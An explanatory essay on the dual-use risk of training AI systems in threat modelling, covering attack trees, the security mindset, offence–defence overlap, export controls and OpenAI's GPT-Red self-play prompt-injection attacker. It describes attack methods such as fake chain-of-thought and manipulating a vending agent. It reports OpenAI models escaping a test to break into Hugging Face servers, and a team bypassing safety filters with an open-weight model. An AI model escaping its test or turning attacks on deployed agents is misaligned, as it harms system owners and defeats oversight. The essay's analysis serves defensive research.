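# Dual-use risk of teaching AI systems adversarial threat modelling

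## What threat modelling is and how an AI system can be taught it

Threat modelling means working out how someone could attack a system, or how it could fail on its own, before either happens, and deciding what to do about it. Software teams do it when they design a login page or a payment service, and it is also useful for planning a bank vault or an election. Developers can also teach it to AI systems, especially large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and increasingly use software tools as well as answering questions. A model that can foresee failures should write safer code and catch more of other people's mistakes. But the skill is dual-use, because people can use a list of a system's weak points to do harm as well as to protect the system.

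### Four questions, a checklist and a tree

Practitioners usually organise threat modelling around four questions. Adam Shostack, a security consultant, refined them between 2006 and 2014, and he and fourteen other specialists later built the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* around them. To answer the first, "What are we working on?", the team builds a picture of the system, often a diagram of how data moves through it, and marks the trust boundaries, where data crosses from a less trusted place to a more trusted one. The team then looks for threats by asking "What can go wrong?" The third question is what to do about those threats. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) says a team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. Finally, the team judges whether it did the job well. Shostack also applies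 the questions outside computing, for example to crossing a busy street.

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE, a checklist for finding threats, at Microsoft in 1999. It covers six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data or code), repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service (putting a system out of action) and elevation of privilege (gaining more access than the owner allowed). Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* recommends checking every component and data flow for all six, because people otherwise look only for the threats they already know.

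An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. In *Attack Trees*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or arrange for a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so they branch from an "OR" node. Learning the combination by eavesdropping requires the thief to listen and the owner to say the numbers aloud, so these two conditions branch from an "AND" node. Once an analyst has put a cost on every bottom branch, they can calculate the cost of each node above. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

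In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a bribe of 20,000 dollars to someone who knows the safe's combination. Suppose the company raises that person's pay, so that a bribe would now cost 80,000 dollars. The cheapest attack would then cost only 60,000 dollars, his figure for hiring thugs to threaten the person. Both attacks target a person rather than the safe itself. The pay raise works against bribery but shifts the attacker to threats, which the company would foresee only if it had included them in its attack tree.

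### The security mindset

Someone still has to think of the attacks that go into a checklist or attack tree. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) describes the habit of mind this takes, which is to think about how to make things fail, whereas engineers think about how to make them work. In one of its examples, a student in a computer security course at the University of Washington collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and wondered who else could collect a car that way.

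Schneier suspects that the security mindset is far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. The Threat Modeling Manifesto disagrees, listing the "Hero Threat Modeler" among its bad patterns and insisting that nobody needs a special gift. There is not much evidence to settle the question. *The security mindset*, by Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, cautiously describes the quality as a way of thinking that some professionals believe gives them an advantage. The disagreement affects how an AI model should be taught. A page of instructions might teach a model most of what it needs if threat modelling is mostly a procedure, but if it is closer to a way of thinking, the model probably needs a lot of practice at breaking things.

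Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, in two fictional dialogues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security professional called Coral divides the security mindset into two parts. The first, "ordinary paranoia", means imagining attacks and blocking them. For example, a programmer who worries that someone will steal the password file encrypts it and hides the key, then perhaps adds another layer to protect the key. The second, deeper part is distrusting one's own assumptions. A programmer who does this stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that nobody can feasibly reverse, so the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Coral adds that adversarial reasoning,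 or thinking like an opponent who looks for weaknesses, is necessary and hard to teach, but easier to teach than the deeper part.

Alignment writers complained that their own field lacked both halves. MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* describes a supposedly safe AI that only makes predictions and answers in text, choosing answers that it predicts will achieve the stated goal. A patient asks it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Someone who asked only how the design would work would have missed this failure.

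MIRI wanted human researchers to have the mindset, and Yudkowsky's dialogue likewise addresses the people who design systems. The case for teaching it to AI systems extends their argument. As models take over more of the design work, either they check how a design will fail or people have to check afterwards, when the work arrives faster than they can read it. Yudkowsky also gives a warning that counts against this extension. He writes that an advanced AI should never run a search that will hurt its makers if the search finds something. A model that looks for holes in its own safeguards is running roughly that kind of search, even when its makers ordered the search to close the holes.

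In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) doubts that the security mindset suits alignment. He argues that security is hard because attackers adapt, so a filter that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none. Training a model, in his view, involves no such opponent. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers, does not adapt to defeat a training technique, so a technique that gives a model good values 99% of the time will go on doing so. Pope adds that machine learning tolerates changes that would break a security system. For example, swapping neighbouring layers of a model does little damage, while swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it.

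Pope's objection is a good one about training, but it applies less widely than it first seems to. Pope grants that some users will attack a model once it is in public use. A model that came out of training with bad aims would also be an opponent, whatever one thinks of the training process. Pope also argues that an AI that knows it is vulnerable to attack, and does not want the attack to succeed, will take steps to protect itself. He thinks such a preference is far easier to instil than perfect immunity. This is a reason to teach models about threats, because a model must know something about its own weak points to protect itself in this way.

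### Knowledge, skill and disposition

"Teaching threat modelling" can mean teaching knowledge, skill or disposition. Knowledge covers the tricks attackers have used and the kinds of software flaw that recur. Skill is the ability to find a weakness in a system that no book describes. Disposition is what a model tends to do with an ability, such as whether it reports a flaw or uses it. Schneier distinguishes knowledge from skill in his essay when he contrasts expertise in a subject with the security mindset. In a comment below the essay, he also distinguishes skill from disposition. A reader asked about the likeness between the security mindset and the criminal one, and Schneier answered that it was "pretty deep and essential". He said the difference lies in how people act on the mindset.

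That answer is fairly comforting for a human professional, because an employer can get to know the disposition of the person who has the skill. It is less settled for a language model, because thousands of strangers may use the same model, and a fraudster who gets it to help has supplied the bad intention himself. Researchers therefore measure offensive capability, the ability to carry out an attack, separately from willingness. A model's refusal is evidence about its willingness but provides little evidence about its ability.

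### Three ways of teaching it

A developer can train a model on texts about failures, such as accident reports, accounts of past break-ins and finished threat models. By learning to predict these texts, the model picks up their facts and vocabulary. It gains mostly knowledge this way, and even that may not be dependable. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) compared models adapted to telecommunications or cybersecurity with their general-purpose counterparts. It tested how well eight models sorted threats into the STRIDE categories, using 52 configurations that varied the model's size, the prompt's wording and the method for choosing each next word. Larger models generally did better, but neither consistently nor well enough for reliable use, and the paper concluded that improvement would take more than extra data or bigger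 models. Sorting threats is a modest test that doesn't show whether a model could find a threat it hadn't been given, and eight models are thin evidence about the most capable systems.

A model can also be rewarded for finding attacks. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries a task many times, and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. The task might be to find an input that crashes a program, with an automatic checker to confirm the crash. This gives the model practice, which texts cannot, and the model may discover methods that no text contains. But if the reward is for crashes, the model gets better at causing crashes, so a designer who wants clear reports and sound repairs has to reward those too.

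The simplest method is a written instruction to consider, before acting, what could go wrong, who might cause it and what would prevent it. A developer can put this instruction in the text that the model reads before each task, or in a document that later training teaches the model to follow. The four questions are already close to such an instruction. An instruction that appears only in the prompt does not change the model itself, so it can draw only on knowledge and skill the model already has. A user with other purposes can also easily write the same instruction.

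### What could go wrong with the teaching

The most obvious worry is that a model that has practised finding flaws in computer systems for defenders can also find them for attackers. The second is manipulation of people. As Schneier's safe example shows, honest threat modelling has to consider bribes, threats and lies, and a model that understands which lies would work on an employee is closer to being able to tell them. The third concerns oversight, meaning the tests, monitoring and human review that developers use to check what a model does. Oversight has weak points too, and a model that has learned to look for weak points might reason about how its developers watch it, and might act on its conclusions.

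How serious these worries are depends partly on whether training in threat modelling creates a capability or only elicits one. Elicitation means bringing out a model's existing ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or light training. Capability creation means training that gives a model an ability it could not show before under any reasonable elicitation. If the training only elicits, a determined attacker could have got the same help from the model without it, so withholding the training protects people mainly from less determined attackers. If the training creates the ability, the training itself introduces the risk.

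Uplift is the gain in performance that one specified thing causes, measured against a comparison without it. The transfer ratio is the gain in offensive score divided by the gain in defensive score from the same training. For example, if a course raised a model's score for finding and repairing flaws by 20 points and its score for carrying out attacks by 5, the transfer ratio would be 5 divided by 20, or 0.25. Training with a low ratio can still be risky, because the two tests may use different scales, and those 5 points could be the difference between an attack that almost works and one that does.

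### A worked example: the refund agent

An AI agent for an online shop might read customers' messages, look up their orders and approve refunds. In its guidance on AI applications, Microsoft advises teams to start from what they want to protect, which here means the shop's money, its customers' trust and the integrity of the agent's actions. A threat model that lists categories of threat might have five lines.

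| What could go wrong | Who or what could cause it | By what route | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The refund goes to the wrong person | A stranger who knows a few details of the order | Weak identity check (spoofing) | Pay only to the account that placed the order |
| 2. The agent accepts a false claim | A dishonest customer | A made-up story, or instructions to the agent hidden in a message | Check claims against delivery records |
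| 3. The refund exceeds the price paid | An outsider or faulty software | A changed amount on its way to the payment system (tampering) | Let the payment system calculate the maximum |
| 4. Nobody can establish who asked for what | A customer, an employee or the agent | Missing records (repudiation) | Log every request and decision where the agent cannot edit it |
| 5. One error repeats until the money is gone | A fraudster or an ordinary bug | Authority without a ceiling | Limit each refund and each day's total; send the rest to a person |

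Line 2 covers the threat specific to AI agents. Security people call the hidden instructions prompt injection. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a full fix is unlikely because the attack exploits the model's intended function of acting on ordinary language.

A fraudster could read the first three lines as a list of things to try: pose as another customer, invent a complaint, alter the sum. A list this general would teach him very little, since people cheated shops in these ways long before there were AI agents. It would become more useful to him if somebody added details, such as which identity question the agent accepts or which kind of story persuades it. A capable model could supply those details, but the shop also needs them to test its own agent.

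Disclosing the safeguards in lines 4 and 5 carries less risk. Knowing that a log exists gives a thief no way in and, if anything, makes him more likely to go elsewhere. The same is true of a spending limit, unless he knows the exact figure and can keep each claim just below it. The shop can therefore tell anyone that it has limits but should keep the numbers to itself.

Yudkowsky's other dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), contains a close parallel. A start-up plans to build drones that buy and sell goods, and Coral asks whether each day's cash is limited to a sum the company could afford to lose, and whether anyone checks paper receipts against the accounts daily. Neither measure requires anyone to guess how a thief will fool the drones. The limit caps the loss from a trick that nobody foresaw, much as hashing protects passwords after an unforeseen theft of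 the password file. A developer might therefore hope to teach a model these defences and leave out most of the practice in attacking, but somebody still has to notice how a defence could be evaded. In line 5, somebody first had to notice that an agent with a limit on each refund, but none on the day's total, could approve a thousand small refunds in a day.

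## Arguments over whether attack and defence are one skill

A developer who hopes to teach a model to defend without teaching it to attack assumes that the two skills can be separated. Many people who work in computer security think they can't. They argue that both sides look for the same flaws, that a defender often has to trigger a flaw to prove it is real, and that training in one is therefore training in the other.

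### The case that they are inseparable

Attackers and defenders clearly look for the same flaws, since a program contains the same mistakes whoever reads it. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a draft guide dated 26 July, Rescorla (2026) expects attackers with similar AI tools to find the same vulnerabilities as defenders and to use them before a repair reaches users. He notes that software maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers who search with language models. These duplicates suggest that the researchers searched in much the same way, though they may only have done so because they asked the same model.

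Defenders need to trigger flaws because code that looks dangerous can be harmless, for example when a check elsewhere in the program keeps the mistake from having any effect. Jaya Baloo is chief operating officer and chief information security officer of the security company Aisle. In a June 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she said that AI-generated reports were overwhelming open-source projects, and that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, was taking a month off from reviewing them. A report with a proof of concept is quicker to judge than a bare suspicion, but a proof of concept is also the starting point for an exploit. Baloo also said that defenders cannot rank threats or plan a response without understanding the attack.

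The same need arises after a break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their cyber capabilities and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's security team tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The safety controls on commercial AI services blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands and exploit code. The team switched to a Chinese open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, and finished within hours a job that usually takes days.

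Ondrejka concludes that the ability to reconstruct an exploit is the same as the ability to build one, and that this is why the controls could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The blocked requests are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a filter that checks only the text of a request will fail to distinguish two people who paste in the same code, even if their abilities differ.

The last step, from shared work to shared training, also goes further than the earlier steps justify. They show that a good defender can do part of an attacker's job, but not how large a part. Anthropic says its models improved at patching and exploiting together, which fits the conclusion, but a general improvement at programming would also explain the joint improvement.

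Some of the people who make this argument would gain from wider access to capable models. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which builds AI planning software for military commands, and he declares this interest. Aisle uses AI to look for software flaws, and Rescorla cites its discoveries in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, as evidence that AI can find new flaws. Rescorla names no funder in his acknowledgements. Saxe (2026) also argues, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, that attackers and defenders can use the same models to find the same bugs, and he mentions no commercial stake.

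### The case that they come apart

The opposing argument is that finding a flaw is only the first stage of an attack. Suppose a program for viewing photographs mishandles very large images. A defender needs one image that crashes the program, to show that the flaw is real, and then a line of code that rejects images of that size. A thief gains little from a crash, and to go further he needs skills that the defender can do without. He has to make an image that gets the program to carry out his instructions, despite the protections modern operating systems have against this, and it has to work on computers set up differently from his own. He then has to avoid monitoring software for long enough to steal something, and to make a living he has to repeat all this against thousands of people.

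Some defensive work takes skills that an attacker rarely needs, such as writing a patch that removes a flaw without breaking anything else, keeping good logs, or reviewing a design so that one broken component cannot expose the rest. Rescorla describes a more ambitious example: rewriting old programs in a language such as Rust that rules out whole classes of memory errors. Programmers have long known that this would help, but it usually cost too much. AI may make it cheap. The developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, recently used an Anthropic model to move it from the language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. Such a rewrite doesn't require finding or exploiting a particular flaw. But Rescorla warns that people cannot easily review so much new code, so it isn't yet clear that these rewrites improve security.

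The division into stages is not entirely clean, because the later stages of an attack have some defensive use and patching has some offensive use. Companies hire penetration testers to imitate a complete attack, including hiding from detection, to learn what their monitoring would miss. An attacker can compare the software before and after a patch to find the mistake it fixed.

Even so, one of Saxe's remarks, made for another purpose, supports the view that attack and defence are separate skills. He writes that attackers can make open-weight models more useful than closed ones by removing their safety training and adding "gain-of-function fine-tuning", meaning further training aimed at attack. If attack and defence were entirely one skill, a model already excellent at defence would gain nothing from that training.

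### A simple model of the overlap

Both arguments fit a model in which each side's performance is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own:

Defence = S + D

Attack = S + A

S stands for the skills that both attackers and defenders need, such as finding and understanding flaws. D stands for skills specific to defence, such as patching and logging, and A for skills specific to attack, such as writing reliable exploits, avoiding detection and working at scale. If training adds s, d and a to these parts, the transfer ratio is the gain in attack skill divided by the gain in defence skill, or (s + a) / (s + d).

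A course that teaches only how to find flaws has a ratio of 1. A course that teaches only patching and adds nothing to S has a ratio of 0. The invented course in the previous section, with its ratio of 0.25, could have added 5 points to the shared part, 15 to the defender's own part and none to the attacker's. A course with lessons on evading antivirus software could raise the ratio above 1.

The skills are partly separable if either D or A affects performance and a course can teach it separately. Few people on either side would deny that patching matters to defence or that hiding matters to attack. The skills are completely separable only if S is zero, and the duplicate reports that Rescorla mentions are strong evidence against that. The disagreement is therefore about how large the shared part is and how much of a given course covers it.

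In *Why You Should Start with the Offense*, Kranch (2019), of the United States Military Academy, gives a rough estimate of the overlap between offensive and defensive cybersecurity courses for people. He started with 135 core concepts from established cybersecurity curricula and excluded 19, such as communication skills, that do not depend on the teaching method. He then used textbooks, syllabuses and lab manuals to judge which of the remaining 116 appeared in each kind of course. He found 97 (84%) in both, 6 only in offensive courses and 13 only in defensive ones.

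Kranch also found that one kind of course covered many of the 97 shared concepts in much more depth than the other. Offensive courses went deeper on 32 of them, including reverse engineering, and defensive courses went deeper on 13, including monitoring. Both taught the remaining 52, or 45% of all 116 concepts, to a similar depth. The list comes from curricula for future professionals, so it probably omits much of what a criminal needs to run large-scale attacks. Kranch was arguing for offensive teaching and did the classification himself, and a count of concepts does not measure what anyone can do.

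*Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (2010), by Mink and Greifeneder, comes closer to measuring learners. They devised a test of security knowledge, used it to compare offensive with defensive teaching, and found a tendency in favour of the offensive approach. This is mild evidence that practising attack improves general understanding of security. The worry about AI is mostly the reverse, that lessons for defenders improve ability in attack, and the strength of transfer could differ between the two directions.

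Simple addition is also a limited model of attack, because an attack usually fails if any stage fails. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage may be better. Suppose an attacker has a 0.4 chance of finding a flaw, a 0.1 chance of turning it into a working exploit and a 0.5 chance of staying hidden. The attacker's overall chance of success is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.02. A defender with the same 0.4 chance of finding the flaw and a 0.9 chance of repairing it has a 0.36 chance of success. Now suppose training doubles the chance of finding the flaw for both. The attacker's chance of success rises to 0.04 and the defender's to 0.72. Twice as many attacks succeed, even though the transfer ratio, which is the attacker's gain divided by the defender's, is only 0.02 / 0.36, or about 0.06. If some other tool later made exploits easy to write, the same training would help the attacker far more.

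### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Whether attack and defence are the same skill, whether spreading the skill does harm, and whether restricting it works are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to the first as an answer to one of the others. Baloo argues for leaving access open because the skills are the same, so defenders need what attackers need. Someone more afraid of misuse could start from the same premise and argue that nobody should teach the skill to a model at all.

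The best objection to the claim that attack and defence are one skill is that much of defence has little to do with ingenious flaws. Saxe says attackers get into most networks through neglect: administrators' pages that anyone on the internet can reach, accounts that need only a password, software with known flaws that nobody has updated, and logs that do not work. Attackers and defenders both look for these problems, but finding them is easier than fixing them in thousands of organisations. To fix them, a model needs patience and knowledge of each organisation's systems more than it needs skill at breaking in. Attack and defence are therefore not identical skills, though they still overlap heavily in the search for new flaws in software.

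A separate question is whether spreading the skill does more harm than good. Baloo, asked for the strongest case for restriction, said that a capable model packs years of expertise into something easy to use, so more people can carry out sophisticated attacks. Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time. Saxe replies that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. He adds that a skilled and well-funded team could already break into any organisation it wanted, so it has less to gain from AI. He also points out that AI tools that help deceive people have been widely available for a few years without transforming attackers' operations.

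Saxe's objection is strong, but it depends on evidence that can quickly become outdated. He published on 1 July, and Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July. The incident does not refute him, because the intruder was OpenAI's own system rather than a criminal's, but it makes past calm a less reliable guide to what attackers could do with such models.

Mozilla's experience suggests that the balance between attack and defence depends partly on who gets a model first. According to Rescorla, Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. An author he cites argued that flaws are finite, so defenders will eventually remove them all. Rescorla doubts that the example applies more widely, because Mozilla had early access to Mythos. If he is right, Mozilla benefited from having the model before attackers did, as well as from the model's skill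 at finding flaws. This is a difficulty for opponents of restriction, because Mozilla could have that head start only if others got the model later.

Open-weight models are the best objection to the claim that restriction works. Rescorla explains that anyone who runs such a model can leave out the developer's filters and fine-tune away its refusals with little loss of ability. Uncensored versions already circulate, and nobody can recall a model after its release. Saxe estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and would rather make closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

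These are good reasons to think restrictions cannot stop determined attackers from using AI, but they may still delay them. Rescorla himself says that attackers who fall back on open-weight models have to supply their own computers and get slightly worse results. Baloo grants that access controls can slow the spread of a capability and raise its cost. A delay of a few months is useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems, but much less so if the same controls shut defenders out, as happened at Hugging Face. Ondrejka proposes verified and logged access for named defenders, but admits that an intruder could steal their credentials.

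All these writers mainly discuss who may use a finished model. Developers decide earlier whether to train a model in the skill, and the remedies at that stage are different. If a developer leaves a lesson out of training, defenders go without it too, and no scheme of verified access can supply it.

### Export controls on "intrusion software"

Governments have tried to define where defence ends and attack begins. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of then 41 states that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, agreed to control tools and knowledge connected with "intrusion software". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) gives a two-part definition of the term. The software had to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeat a computer's protective measures. It also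 had to extract or alter data, or change a program's normal course to make it carry out outside instructions. The definition exempted debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which defenders and ordinary programmers use to see how a program works.

This line is close to the one that the case for separability suggests, because hiding and defeating protections belong to the later stages of an attack, but it also covered defenders' work. The Bureau, part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed in 2015 to require a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It said the controls covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. It would normally refuse a licence for anything that supported rootkits, which conceal an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws still unknown to the software's maker.

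According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), almost 300 comments followed, many objecting that the wording was too broad, that the licences would burden legitimate business and that the control on technology could cripple security research. The United States went back to the other Wassenaar states, and in December 2017 they published three changes. They narrowed the hardware and software controls to "command and control" tools, which operators use to direct intrusion software. They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, and products that only deliver basic software updates.

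The American rule of 2021 went further in the same direction. It allowed exports to most destinations without an individual licence, but restricted certain governments and other buyers. It also withheld this permission if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that somebody would use the item on a system without its owner's authorisation. The Bureau counted 980 shipments in existing categories in 2020, of which 120 would need a licence under the new rule.

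The drafters first defined the software by what it does, but they ended up relying heavily on who receives it and why. The first definition also covered testers' tools, because these are supposed to do what attackers' tools do. Offensive tools went onto the Wassenaar list in 2013, though Baloo recalls the episode as a fight to keep them off it. They stayed on the list in a narrower form, so it was possible to draw some kind of line.

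The history is less informative about AI. Clumsy wording in 2013 does not prove that the skills are the same, since the drafters were classifying products and never tested what anyone could learn. A definition that relies on purpose is also harder to apply to a chatbot, because an exporter can check who the customer is, while a chatbot often cannot verify what a user says. The American rule also did not cover published software and technology, which include the public code and textbooks from which language models learn.

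### The virus-writing course at Calgary

The University of Calgary tried to confine an offensive skill by controlling where students practised it. *University of Calgary to Offer Virus-Writing Class* (Fisher, 2003) reported in May 2003 that the university had announced a course on "Computer Viruses and Malware" in which students would write malicious programs. Similar courses existed in the United States and Europe, but according to ITBusiness.ca, the Calgary assignments would involve creating malware under controlled conditions. John Aycock, who taught the course, believed that a professional who wants to stop viruses should also be able to write one. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) quoted his view and called the course an extreme case of barking up the wrong tree.

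Much of the anti-virus profession agreed with Virus Bulletin. Graham Cluley of the anti-virus company Sophos told Times Higher Education that none of his employees who had stopped malicious code had ever needed to write a new virus. His evidence concerns people who already had the skill, and it shows only that writing viruses is unnecessary, when doing so could still be a quicker way to learn.

Two professional groups, the Anti-Virus Information Exchange Network and the Anti-Virus Information and Early Warning System, condemned the course in a joint statement, which eWeek's *virus writing course stirs controversy* reported. They proposed that students instead write safe programs that demonstrate how an infection gets in, without the code that lets a virus reproduce. This distinction is much like the one between a proof of concept and an attack at scale, and the critics evidently thought a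 teacher could maintain it. Doug Dagworthy, a supporter of the course, replied that real virus writers already had all the tools they needed, in effect denying that the course gave them any uplift.

Aycock and Barker (2004), in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*, describe the precautions. Students spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics before they entered the laboratory, and signed an agreement that the university's lawyers wrote. They worked in pairs, and a machine would not run unless both partners had logged in. The room had brick walls, a single door, two cameras and no connection to any outside network. When the course ended, the staff wiped the hard drives. Aycock and Barker treated the merits of the teaching method as outside their paper's scope, and suggested that someone try to measure whether the non-technical safeguards worked.

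Later courses do little to fill that gap. EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* reports that Calgary's next course got a warmer response, and that the head of one filtering company said he would rather hire an engineer who had already learned how such programs work. Schneier notes in *Teaching Viruses and Worms* that no new malware escaped from a later course at Sonoma State University, but also that none of the students there wrote a virus for a class project. That result therefore doesn't test the Calgary method.

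The dispute shows that people who agree on the aim of a course can still disagree about which exercise crosses from defence into attack. It did not measure how well the graduates defended anything, or how much more they could attack. The precautions contained the viruses the students wrote, but the students left with the ability to write more, along with any effect the lectures on law and ethics had on how they were inclined to use it. Similarly, a sealed test environment can contain a model's practice attacks during training, but the model keeps the skill after it leaves that environment.

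## Experiments that train models to attack other models

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models to attack other language models, mostly to make the targets harder to fool. Unlike the Calgary course, these experiments measured how well the attacks worked and, in most cases, how well the defenders resisted them. Most groups used self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other.

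The attacks fall into two broad classes. Prompt injection uses hidden instructions, like those that threatened the refund agent. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse.

### How self-play red teaming works

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, the largest of these attackers, in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how each round of the attacker's training works. The defender might be, for example, an assistant that reads its owner's email and updates a calendar.

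1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the assistant to send a private file to a stranger.
2. The attacker rewrites one piece of content that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them before it submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack obeyed the rules. An attack that broke them earns nothing.
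4. The defender continues its task and reads the altered email. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender earns one if it ignores the planted instructions and still updates the calendar.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models, and another round begins.

The checks in step 3 guard against reward hacking. An attacker that could rewrite the owner's instructions would win easily, but the defender would learn little from losing because outsiders don't have that power. The defender has to finish its task because otherwise it could stay safe by ignoring all email, which would make it useless as an assistant.

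Wallace and colleagues found that an untrained attacker succeeded much more often when it could learn from each failure than when it made the same number of independent attempts. This advantage grew with the number of attempts.

In small self-play trials, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as the attacker found a method that worked, then fell as the defender learned to resist it. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more complex ones later.

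### GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. They made most of the training tasks by converting existing ones, including web browsing, email and programming tasks, and mixed in some of OpenAI's standard training so that GPT-Red would still follow instructions and answer honestly.

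GPT-Red trained against many defenders at once. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of methods. Training against a varied group rewarded it for probing each defender's particular weaknesses. In one trial with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always beat the other eight, so the attacker had apparently tailored them to individual defenders.

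OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by rebuilding the scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which human red-teamers planted prompt injections for AI agents to read. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the model found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while people did so in 13%. The scenarios and goals were new to GPT-Red, but GPT-5.1 comes from the same family as the models it trained against.

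Some of that lead came from practising on the defender. GPT-5.5, without the special training, roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack with no access to the defender, and did much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did better still with the same access. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

The most informative comparison is between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, because GPT-Red is GPT-5.5 with added training in attacking other models. OpenAI gave both the same tools and the same ten data-theft tasks against a programming agent, and ran each attacker three times. They performed about equally on the easy tasks, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The training therefore improved performance beyond what prompting and tools had achieved, though it may have drawn out a hidden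 ability rather than created a new one. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's developers, said in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that it was "extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack that it has discovered".

GPT-Red also succeeded against a live agent that Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent set prices, ordered stock and talked to customers. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. This is only one case, and the simulation closely resembled the real agent, but the attacks worked on a system that GPT-Red had not been trained against.

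The developers say GPT-Red also found a class of attack that was new to them, which they call fake chain-of-thought. Another research group discovered it independently at about the same time. GPT-Red has had less training with images, jailbreaks and attacks that unfold over a conversation, and SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as weak at the last of these.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. This part of the training rewarded GPT-5.6 for resisting attacks and finishing its tasks, never for attacking. On a hard set of fake chain-of-thought attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

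GPT-Red can't account for all of this enormous difference. GPT-5.1 is a reasonable baseline in one respect, because OpenAI had not yet begun to train its production models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. That training began with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. But the models also differ in many other ways, and the test attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had trained in the same way as GPT-Red.

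Wallace and colleagues also ran a smaller, properly controlled comparison. They trained copies of a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: an untrained model, an untrained model that could test its drafts, and a model that improved through self-play. They tested all the defenders on attacks held out from training. The defender trained against the self-play attacker gained robustness fastest and ended up the most robust. This is better evidence that self-play itself helps, though it covers only direct prompt injections, where the attacker writes to the model instead of planting text for it to find.

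Several other tests checked whether GPT-5.6 had merely memorised the attacks in its training. OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also kept whole datasets and all of agentic programming out of the training data and used them for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89%. OpenAI also replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, though a marking error initially made one look successful. Because people wrote those attacks, this result depends less on the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce.

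A model can also look robust because it refuses more or does less. OpenAI says it checked for this and found that GPT-5.6's general abilities were unaffected. Like all the GPT-5.6 results, this finding comes from OpenAI's own tests.

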